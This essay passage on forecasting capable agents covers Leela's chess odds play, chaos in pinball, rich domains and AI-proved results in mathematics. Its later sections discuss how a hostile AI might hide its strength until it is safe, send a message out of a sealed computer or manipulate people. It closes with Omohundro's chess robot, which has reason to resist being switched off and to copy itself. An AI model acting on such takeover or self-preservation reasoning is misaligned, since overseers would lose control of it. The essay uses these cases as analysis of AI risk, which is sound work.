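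The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, again at knight odds, with 15 minutes a player plus 10 seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. By July 2025 Nakamura had lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2, and another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots on computers at home and tunes their settings, wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to matter more.

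People do better when they have time to think. In November 2025, a club in Jerusalem held an event at which strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares this with blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50:

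| Time for each player | Average rating of opponents | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |

Leela's performance is the rating at which the Elo formula would predict its score. It was about 600 points lower in the slow games in Jerusalem, where Leela still moved at blitz speed and only the humans had more time to think. The comparison is rough because the two sets of opponents were very different. Most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest. If these players were underrated, Leela's true performance was higher than 2321 and the effect of thinking time was somewhat smaller.

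The Jerusalem players had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela at rook odds. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's. Nobody won with less than 97 percent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. Most of Leela's wins came through complications that a master can usually work out given enough time, but Leela kept creating them until the master missed something.

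The largest test of a bigger handicap came in March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, at 3 minutes a player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on those terms, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, 20 to 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss. Leela often closed the position so that its opponent couldn't make progress without giving material back. The games that humans won took more than 70 moves on average.

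With an hour or more on the clock, a strong human player can still hold their own against Leela with a head start much smaller than a queen. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two games at knight odds, lost one and drew five. After Jerusalem, Leela's developers estimated that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

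### Which opponent the engine plans for

Suppose an engine is a queen down and is choosing between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 5 percent chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The other move sets a trap, which gives the engine a 60 percent chance if the opponent misses the one good reply and a 1 percent chance if the opponent finds it.

An engine that expects the best reply values each move a by the worst thing that can follow it:

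value(a) = the smallest V(a, b) over all replies b

where V(a, b) is the engine's chance of winning after move a and reply b. That gives 5 percent for the quiet move and 1 percent for the trap, so the engine plays quietly. An engine with a model of a fallible opponent takes an average instead, weighted by how likely this opponent is to choose each reply:

value(a) = the sum of P(b, given a) × V(a, b) over all replies b

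If the opponent misses the good reply 3 times in 10, the trap is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.7 percent. The trap becomes the better move once the chance of a miss exceeds about 7 percent. Both engines play to win and evaluate the positions correctly, but they choose different moves because one of them wrongly assumes that the opponent will play perfectly.

Joshi (2025) found in *Search-contempt* that this mistake can grow as an engine searches more. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations and ordinarily spends more effort, for both sides, on moves that have turned out well so far. The deeper it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent, and the worse its own traps look. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won more often with 800 positions per move than with 100, but with 20,000 its win rate fell almost to the level it had with 100.

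Joshi's remedy was to stop the imagined opponent from improving. At each of the opponent's turns in the tree, the search chooses replies in the usual way for a small number of tries, then freezes the proportions. Suppose the limit is five, and the search tries one reply three times and another twice. From then on, it uses the first reply 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, even after finding that the second loses at once. The search keeps improving the engine's own moves as before.

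| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as expected scores, the difference in the last row is about 450 Elo points. More search helped KataGo against its adversary, and it helps almost any engine in an ordinary game. Here, the same increase in search helped or hurt the engine depending on which opponent its search assumed.

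The developers also trained the networks themselves to model human error. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman described training each network on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a Leela network and networks that had learned to imitate people. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same thread that the two sides never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to give odds with one colour and play like a person with the other, and the search can look for replies that people tend to miss.

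In a comment on titotal's essay, KataGo's main developer described a milder version of the idea. In some of KataGo's training games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information as they play. The side with more search learns to choose positions where mistakes are likely, while the other side learns to keep things simple, much as Navara did.

An engine that exploits its opponent takes a risk. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares it to a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper against someone fond of rock, which wins until the other person switches to scissors. Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange, or choose a strange pawn structure that people have little experience with, and an equally strong engine would probably punish such moves. Kaufman disputed part of this, arguing that whoever is behind should avoid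 equal exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be down by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. This is also titotal's reason for the player who is ahead to exchange pieces.

The engine's model of its opponent can also be wrong. Leela plays as though its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. So when the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows a draw by repetition, even if it would probably have beaten that person by playing on. Weaker players tend to accept these draws. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, posted the results of 14 blitz games at rook odds in the thread about Nakamura. Restrepo won none but drew five, sometimes by blocking the position and moving the king between two squares. Nakamura had also drawn five of 14, and won two.

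### How much of titotal's case survives

titotal wrote that an amateur can beat Stockfish with an extra queen, and that is still true. It does not carry over to every engine of Stockfish's class. titotal had a Lichess rating of 1600 in rapid games, so even the first queen-odds version of Leela, at about 1800, should have scored 76 percent in them. By December 2024 the queen-odds bot performed at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Against a player rated 2000, titotal's expected score would be about 9 percent, where it had been about 90 percent against Stockfish. These are estimates from ratings, but they leave little doubt about who would be the favourite.

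titotal's own result contained a hint that something was wrong. In a passage that titotal quoted, Kaufman had explained that odds matter less among weaker players, who lose pieces by accident anyway. On Kaufman's figures, a knight makes up for about 600 rating points when a player of 2400 gives it to one of 1800, for 200 when a player of 1100 gives it to one of 900, and for perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Yet a queen had apparently lifted titotal from 1100 to the equivalent of about 3900, a gain of 2,800 points. Ratings are unreliable over such distances, but so large a gain for so weak a player suggests that the engine was handling the handicap badly.

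For strong players, titotal's conclusion holds up much better. Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a typical international master, rated 2400, should come out ahead at queen odds in blitz with 5 minutes a player and 3 seconds a move, while a typical 2300 player should come out behind. With more time, the master needs only rook odds. These players know how to turn extra material into a win. titotal made the same point by describing how a parent could beat titotal at queen odds when titotal was a child and didn't yet know how to use the advantage.

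In chess, some handicap is always large enough to stop the stronger player from winning, because a king on its own can't give checkmate. But this is of little use to a forecaster, because whether a queen is enough depends on the opponent, the time limit and the engine. titotal tested it with an engine that wasn't trying to make an amateur make mistakes.

Someone forecasting the queen-odds games from the players' general ratings could not have distinguished Stockfish from Leela. Both are superhuman at ordinary chess, both play to win, and both start from the same position. The result depended on how the engine searched and the kind of opponent it modeled. An Elo rating from ordinary games measures how well an engine does from equal positions, usually against opponents that seldom blunder. A forecast has to be based on the agent's ability in the game it is about to play, including the position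 it starts from.

Ten games against Stockfish showed fairly well how it plays at queen odds, but its failures there were weak evidence of the limits of other engines. Several of titotal's readers said so in advance and predicted that an engine trained to trick people would do far better.

### Would people lose to a superintelligence?

titotal had played these games to test an argument about artificial intelligence. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. By titotal's account, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

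Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Adler's review of the book, they call forecasts of outcomes "easy calls", such as that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water or that Stockfish will beat you at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares's own easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

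Starting conditions matter more in the chess example than in the ice cube example. An ice cube melts in a warm room however its molecules are arranged, but Stockfish, which beats an amateur from the usual starting position, lost nine games out of ten when it began without a queen. Predicting the winner is easy only for someone who already knows the position. Applying the chess example to people and a superintelligence therefore requires a further argument about what each side would have at the start and what it could do with it. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter "We'd Lose", their book goes beyond the analogy to discuss how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer and how long it would need to gain a decisive lead in technology.

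titotal's case for the human side is that the starting position could be very lopsided. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for its electricity and its computers. titotal added that people might have the help of another AI, less intelligent but under their control. titotal didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in such a conflict. It would have to be much more than a 30 percent advantage in numbers, since generals have often beaten larger armies, and titotal granted that secrecy, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side.

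Critics focused on the condition that people discover the AI early. A chess player can't decide when the game begins or hide that it is being played. A capable AI with few resources would have strong reason to cooperate, make allies and gather strength quietly until it no longer needed to fear a fight. One commenter argued that in stories where such an AI goes to war at its weakest moment, it follows a worse plan than a person in its place would think of.

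Suppose, for illustration, that people would win 90 percent of conflicts with a hostile AI that began early and 5 percent of those that began late. If they have a 20 percent chance of discovering the AI early, their overall chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Making them certain to win an early conflict would raise that only to 0.24, while tripling the chance of early discovery to 60 percent would raise it to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. With these numbers, a forecaster would gain far more by studying how well people can detect a hostile AI than by measuring how large a material advantage is needed to outweigh a given advantage in skill.

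The balance of resources might also change before anyone noticed a conflict. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources than people do. The AIs would then not start with a disadvantage in resources, and they could win without being much more intelligent than people.

Another objection to the analogy is that chess players take turns. An engine that finds its move in a millisecond must still wait for its opponent, whereas an AI that thinks much faster than people could act many times before they responded. The odds games provide some evidence here, because a chess clock also limits how long people can think. Players with an extra rook did about 600 points worse in blitz than in slow games. If an AI forced people to decide quickly, their advantage in resources would probably count for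 less.

One reader thought titotal's experiment was worthless for this purpose because we can't infer what people would need against a superintelligence from the material an amateur needs against Stockfish. Another replied that it was at least a fair test of something, because if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming handicap, we would have had more reason to worry about a badly outnumbered AI. By the same reasoning, Leela's later results give us more reason to worry than titotal's did. It's hard to judge how much more, because an AI in a real conflict would have options that have no counterpart in chess.

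Some differences between chess and the world favour people. Chess players see the whole board, but an AI might not know where every bunker and submarine is, and it couldn't work that out without evidence. Chance also matters more outside chess. One commenter compared a struggle for control to forecasting the weather a year ahead, which a genius would do little better than anyone else. The more intelligent side might win on average over many such struggles and still lose the only one that takes place.

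Another difference is that Leela played hundreds of thousands of training games, many of them against imitations of people, before it became formidable at odds. Its developers could watch it lose, adjust it and try again. An AI could hardly rehearse a war with humanity that way. It would have to use people's writings and past behaviour to learn how they make mistakes, though one of titotal's readers counted an AI's vast knowledge as a resource in its own right. Before Leela had that practice, it had little more than a setting that adjusted its play for a weaker opponent. It could already have troubled titotal while playing without its queen, but it lost 7 to 3 to Navara with only a knight missing.

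## What must the domain be like for the forecast to hold?

An agent can want something, be more capable than everyone around it, start from a good position and still fail, because skill doesn't decide the result of every task. Other people may already do the task perfectly, luck may matter more than skill, or what the agent wants may be impossible. An agent can also do better than forecast if the domain has ways to succeed that the forecaster never considered.

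### Ceilings on skill

In tic-tac-toe, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. A computer can quickly check them all and confirm that either player can always force a draw, which most people learn to do as children. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player can therefore only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. A spectator who expects the smarter player to win such a game because it wants to win will always be wrong.

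The best result a player can get depends on the opponent. A perfect player can beat a child who is still learning, and can win more often by knowing which mistakes children make. To forecast a draw, one has to know that both players are competent, but not which of them is cleverer.

Tasks without an opponent have ceilings too. Suppose the fastest route to the airport takes 25 minutes at the speed limit with every light green. If a friend usually takes 27 minutes, even the best law-abiding driver can save at most two minutes.

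*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why people may already perform a task about as well as possible. The task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also from the research group AI Impacts, uses tic-tac-toe as an example of an easy task and pinball as an example of a hopeless one. Chess lies between them, since people can play it well but are far from perfect.

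Even where much better performance is possible, each gain in intelligence may improve an agent's performance only a little. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, and that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion. Finding the best rules of thumb for running a company may take as much skill as any other task, even if each further gain in intelligence adds less. A superintelligent manager's advantage might then be smaller than expected, but it wouldn't be close to zero.

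### Chance

Luck can keep the outcome of a single game uncertain however well the agent plays. A card player with perfect skill might still win only 55 percent of games against a regular opponent because of the luck of the deal. A spectator who knows this should give the player a 55 percent chance of winning the next game, and learning more about the player would not raise that forecast.

A match of many games is different. If there are no draws and n is odd, the player wins the match by winning more than half of the n games:

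P(wins the match) = the sum of C(n, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games the player wins.

| Games in the match | Chance that the better player wins it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins 55.55 of 101 games on average and needs 51 for a majority. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the total, is √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 games. The average is also about 5 wins above half, so luck overturns the result roughly one time in six. In 1,001 games, the average is about 50 wins above half, while the standard deviation grows only to about 16, so luck rarely overturns the result.

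Luck evens out like this only if it affects each game separately. If the players drew lots before the match for a marked deck that would decide every game, and the better player had a 55 percent chance of getting it, that player would have a 55 percent chance of winning the match, whether it lasted one game or a thousand. So the forecaster has to know how many separate chance events the result depends on, which may be far fewer than the number of games.

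### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The ball in a pinball machine follows simple, deterministic laws, but its path still looks random. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how soon even the best prediction of that path must fail.

The calculation simplifies the machine to three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless table. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and the ball travels at least L = 5 cm from one to the next. The player aims to keep the ball bouncing among them as long as possible.

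Consider two possible paths of the ball that run side by side, a tiny distance x apart. They meet the curved bumper at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. Measured from the bumper's centre, the angle between these points is at least x/R. A rebound doubles the angle, so the paths leave the bumper at an angle of at least 2x/R to each other. By the time they reach the next bumper, the gap between them is

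new gap ≥ L × 2x/R = (2 × 5/2) × x = 5x

Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N times its original size. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5^12 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that seemed to be heading for the middle of one might miss it completely. Systems that magnify small uncertainties this way are called chaotic.

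More precise measurement can make a seemingly random outcome predictable. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* observed that a fair coin is unpredictable to the person who tosses it but not to a robot that watches the toss with a high-speed camera. In pinball, however, better measurement helps very little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a prediction of about three bounces, since the error is then 1.25 cm and the next bounce makes it more than 6 cm. A camera a million times as accurate would add only eight or nine bounces. It would then be measuring single atoms, and quantum mechanics would prevent it from doing much better, because the more precisely the ball's position is measured, the less certain its velocity becomes.

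If a player can only launch a ball and then watch, nobody should forecast that the ball will follow a chosen path for fifty bounces, however intelligent the player is.

Chaos does less harm to forecasts about averages. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations are less accurate after about ten days than guesses based on the local historical record. But that record still supports a forecast that next July will be warmer than next January in Paris. Such forecasts work as long as the averages hold steady, which they don't in some chaotic systems.

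### Can an agent control what it can't predict?

Heninger went on to argue that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits how skilled a player can be. He also acknowledged that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them. They score by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

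The essayist Gwern thought this admission destroyed the argument. In a comment under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Gwern objected that the argument draws a conclusion about a player's skill from a calculation about a ball that nobody touches. Another reader quoted Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by fatigue.

Gwern also argued that an agent that reacts quickly can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if uncontrolled, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

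Speed helps so much because it lets the player correct errors before they compound. In the pinball calculation, the error grows fivefold with each bounce. If the player has a machine that sees the ball to within 0.1 mm and can nudge it back on course after every bounce, the error grows only to 0.5 mm before each correction. After a thousand bounces, the ball is still within 0.5 mm of the intended path, although the machine has never had to predict more than one bounce ahead. If it could correct the ball only after every fifth bounce, the error would reach 5^5 × 0.1 mm, or about 31 cm, and the ball would be lost.

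A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the agent can observe and correct what is happening, compared with how fast errors grow. Readers of LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued over whether an agent can control anything beyond its ability to predict. The example of the machine that nudges the ball suggests that the agent's predictions have to last only until its next correction. One of these readers noted that a chaotic system stops doing what the agent wants soon after the agent loses contact with it. For instance, seeding clouds can partly control the weather, but AI Impacts notes that anyone doing so would have to adjust their efforts daily.

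This distinction lets forecasters judge two kinds of plan separately. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI having factories that can kill everyone. That plan is absurd because chaos would prevent any intelligence from predicting every link from the start. But chaos is no reason to dismiss a plan that an AI adjusts every day while staying in touch with people.

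The same question arises about manipulating one person. Heninger and Johnson suggested that if parts of the brain are chaotic, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone will respond, and would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them. One reader replied that people manipulate each other all the time without such predictions. Another was somewhat comforted that the manipulator might have to keep intervening, because a retreat in the countryside could then be enough to clear a victim's mind.

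Heninger's calculation is convincing for a pinball player who can only launch the ball, but not for one who has flippers. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the broader argument would apply equally to people, who do make successful plans in a chaotic world. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, or that there is no way around the chaotic parts. One would have to show both to conclude that a superintelligence could do little more than people can.

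### Goals that nobody can reach

Quick corrections and perfect skill are useless if the target set is empty, meaning that no possible outcome would satisfy the agent's goal. Mathematics has clear examples of such goals.

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. You can walk along a cube's edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps, so its diameter is 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a polytope's diameter never exceeds its number of sides minus its number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but the diameter in that counterexample was only about 5 percent above Hirsch's limit. That left a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which states that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides n and dimensions d, such as n² + d³.

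In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a large online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its unreleased AI models, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified.

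Suppose someone makes two forecasts a month earlier. They think the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false. They also think an AI prover has a 90 percent chance of finding a proof if the conjecture is true, and the same chance of finding a disproof if it is false. The last column is for a stronger prover, with a 99 percent chance in either case.

| Forecast | Prover | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
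| It will settle the conjecture if asked to settle it | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| It will prove the conjecture if asked to prove it | 0.45 | 0.495 |

The forecast that a strong enough prover would settle the conjecture was sound, because a disproof counted as success and one could be found. The forecaster was also right to give a proof less than an even chance. The conjecture is false, so the prover could not have found a valid proof, and a forecaster who predicted one from the prover's brilliance alone would have been wrong.

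Even the forecast that the prover would settle the question assumed that a proof or disproof existed and was short enough to write down. Mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove some statements from their usual axioms, and other statements may have a proof or disproof that is too long for anyone to write down. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture turned out to take 57 pages.

A prover asked for an impossible proof might, for example, report a disproof, give up or produce a proof with a hidden mistake. One has to know more about its goal to forecast which it will do. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked its model to do.

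Experts' opinions about what is possible can also be wrong. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. He thought a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a better one, which gains about 1 percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation that people missed it partly because they would have had to doubt Erdős's established opinion enough to seriously attempt a disproof. Anyone who based their forecast on that opinion would have expected a strong prover to prove the conjecture.

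Even if one goal is proved impossible, the broader purpose behind it may still be achievable. Mathematicians cared about the Hirsch conjecture because of linear programming, which is used for problems such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses with limited stock. The standard technique, the simplex method, moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. Huiberts explains that if the shortest path can be enormously long, no version of the method that keeps strictly to the corners can always be fast. But practical programs shift the problem's limits slightly instead of keeping strictly to the corners, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a method of this kind is fast. On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI also released a different algorithm that solves linear programs in a number of steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the data contain.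 Someone who concluded from the disproof that nobody would find a guaranteed fast method would have been wrong.

### Logical chess and real chess

A domain is rich only if the forecaster can neither search it for all the best strategies nor easily show that some event or goal is impossible.

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky uses "logical chess" to mean chess in an imagined universe that contains only the board and two players, where the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Logical chess is much too large to search, but it is not a rich domain, because anyone can use its rules to prove that certain things will never happen. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, whoever is playing.

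A chess game in the real world is rich. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of a real player's options. The player can annoy the opponent, drug them, bribe them with candy or a promise to lose future games, or switch pieces while they aren't looking. The player can also bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A player who wants only what winning would bring, such as the prize money, may get it without playing.

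Even in tic-tac-toe, the ceiling on performance holds only if the players can do nothing but make moves in the game. Yudkowsky's perfect tic-tac-toe player could do better than a draw if it got onto the internet and offered a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

A domain's richness also depends on what the agent can affect. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board, because it only chooses moves. A human player could knock it over, and so could an AI with a robot arm. An agent that refuses to cheat has fewer options than one willing to cheat, so someone who knows which limits the agent will keep to can safely ignore many of the possibilities on Arbital's list.

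### Successes that nobody listed

A rich domain makes it more likely that a capable agent will find some way to succeed. Suppose a forecaster knows of three ways for an agent to get what it wants, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. If the agent can try all three, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent. If the agent can also try seven equally good ways that the forecaster doesn't know about, its real chance is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The forecaster would greatly underestimate the agent despite being right about the three known ways.

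The calculation assumes that the agent can try another route after one fails. If a failed bribe gets a chess player banned, the player can't try the other routes. A rich domain also has more ways for the agent to be stopped, whether by opponents or by accident, and some of those will be missing from the forecaster's list too.

An incomplete list does more damage to a forecast of how the agent will succeed. Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways a player could convince someone that they had set a record on a pinball machine, and Gwern describes the list as incomplete. The player could move the ball with magnets, pretend to play while a paid professional controls the machine remotely, bribe the machine's owner to add a name to the high-score table, or change their own name to the current record holder's. They could also build a new machine that nobody else has played, so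 that any score is the highest.

Someone who forecasts that a determined and ingenious cheat will get their name to the top of the score table may well be right. But they could be wrong if they also forecast that the cheat will beat the old score, because the cheat may get the record without playing. The second forecast assumes that getting the record requires playing well.

Forecasters can't list what they haven't thought of, but they can reserve some probability for it. The mill's neighbour divided all their probability among flats, a hotel and a depot, which left nothing for a film studio. Keeping back 10 percent would lower the three figures from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 45, 27 and 18. The neighbour could decide how much to keep back by checking how often developers in the town had done something nobody expected.

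Sometimes a forecaster wouldn't recognise the solution even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but if shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't know enough physics to see why it would work. They could still correctly forecast that a sufficiently able engineer would make the house cooler.

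Researchers can overlook an unexpected result even after it appears in print. In November 2026 OpenAI released a long proof by one of its models about how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step of the proof also establishes that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been stuck on questions of this kind since the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. A person listing the possible outcomes of a project on matrix multiplication would probably not have included it.

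### Are almost all real domains rich?

Arbital claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world interact with many others. More precisely, it claims that for any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than reporting which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms, we should assume at least a one in three chance that we can't keep all of its possible strategies in mind.

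Pinball and chess support the claim, since both look narrow but offer dozens of unexpected ways to influence the outcome. An older engineering example shows the same thing without an intelligent agent. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that help, was looking for a circuit that would act as a clock. It produced a radio that took its timing from signals in the surroundings. The people who set up the search had assumed that only the transistors were involved.

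But interaction alone doesn't give an agent a strategy. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but Arbital treats this as a probable exception because an AI could hardly isolate any effect there that it could control. Chaos makes such exceptions more common. An agent can't use a connection if it can't follow the consequences of its action or keep correcting them.

Arbital's figure of one in three is a judgement, not based on a count of cases. It is a reasonable rule of caution for people who build powerful systems, because one overlooked strategy could be disastrous. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy could err as much by inventing strange possibilities for a simple agent as by overlooking real ones for a clever agent.

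If the claim is true, blocking every known route can't make anyone nearly certain that the agent will fail. Suppose engineers have blocked every way they can think of for an AI to send a message out of a sealed computer. They estimate a one in three chance that it has options they haven't considered, and a one in two chance that it would succeed if it had them. The chance that it gets a message out is then ⅓ × ½, or about 17 percent, even if every barrier they built works perfectly. They could lower that figure by giving the AI so few options that the domain really is narrow, but they would also have to know that they had succeeded. Arbital describes this as a central difficulty for one approach to building safe question-answering machines.

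### Forecasting that an agent will fail

Even in the real world, forecasters can be nearly certain that a smarter agent will fail if their forecast rests on a limit that applies to every possible route to its goal, including routes nobody has thought of.

The speed of light is such a limit. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a computer on Earth that signals a vehicle on Mars must wait at least six minutes for a reply. A forecaster can say this about any agent without knowing its goals or plans. They can also correctly forecast that no computer on Earth could steer the vehicle around a sudden obstacle. But they could be wrong to forecast that an AI on Earth would fail to keep the vehicle safe, because the AI might send a copy of itself to Mars.

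Chaos supports forecasts of failure in the same limited way. Nobody can work out today whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon next year. But an agent that could make it rain there, and kept control of the weather until then, could correctly announce today that it would rain.

Mathematical proofs set limits that are at least as firm. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two square matrices takes 2³, or 8, times as much work when their length and width double. Later methods reduced the exponent below 3, but for decades nobody knew how far it could fall. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes OpenAI's November 2026 answer that no exact method can have an exponent below 2.25. For large matrices, each doubling must therefore multiply the work by at least about 2^2.25, or 4.8. We can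 forecast that no AI, however capable, will find a general exact method with an exponent of 2.1. The limit does not cover cases where an approximate answer is enough or where most of the numbers in the matrices are zeros.

A limit that experts believe in but have not proved is a much weaker basis for a forecast. One example is the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from the late 1990s and concerns the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The hypothesis was that, in the worst cases, even the best possible method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody had proved it, but hundreds of papers relied on it. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted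 it on 16 October 2026, and that there was a version of the refutation in Lean by the next day. In September, most of the field would have agreed with a forecast that no machine would ever find a faster method.

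## What can be predicted about an agent whose final goals are unknown?

The mill's neighbour was most sure that the site would be back in use, because all three of the developer's possible goals required it. They could have been just as sure of some earlier steps. Flats, a hotel and a depot all need money and planning permission, so a capable developer will probably look for a lender and apply to the council. This forecast would hold even if she wanted the film studio that the neighbour never thought of, because a studio needs both too.

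Money and permission are instrumental goals here, things an agent pursues because they help it reach a final goal. Instrumental convergence applies the neighbour's reasoning to nearly all goals instead of just a few. Hardly any final outcome would satisfy nearly every goal, so the forecast has to be about what the agent will try to get or keep along the way.

### The chess robot and its off switch

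Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, which it calls drives. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. If someone turns the robot off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take whatever resources would help it play.

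The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. The robot could be a neural network, a theorem prover or anything else.

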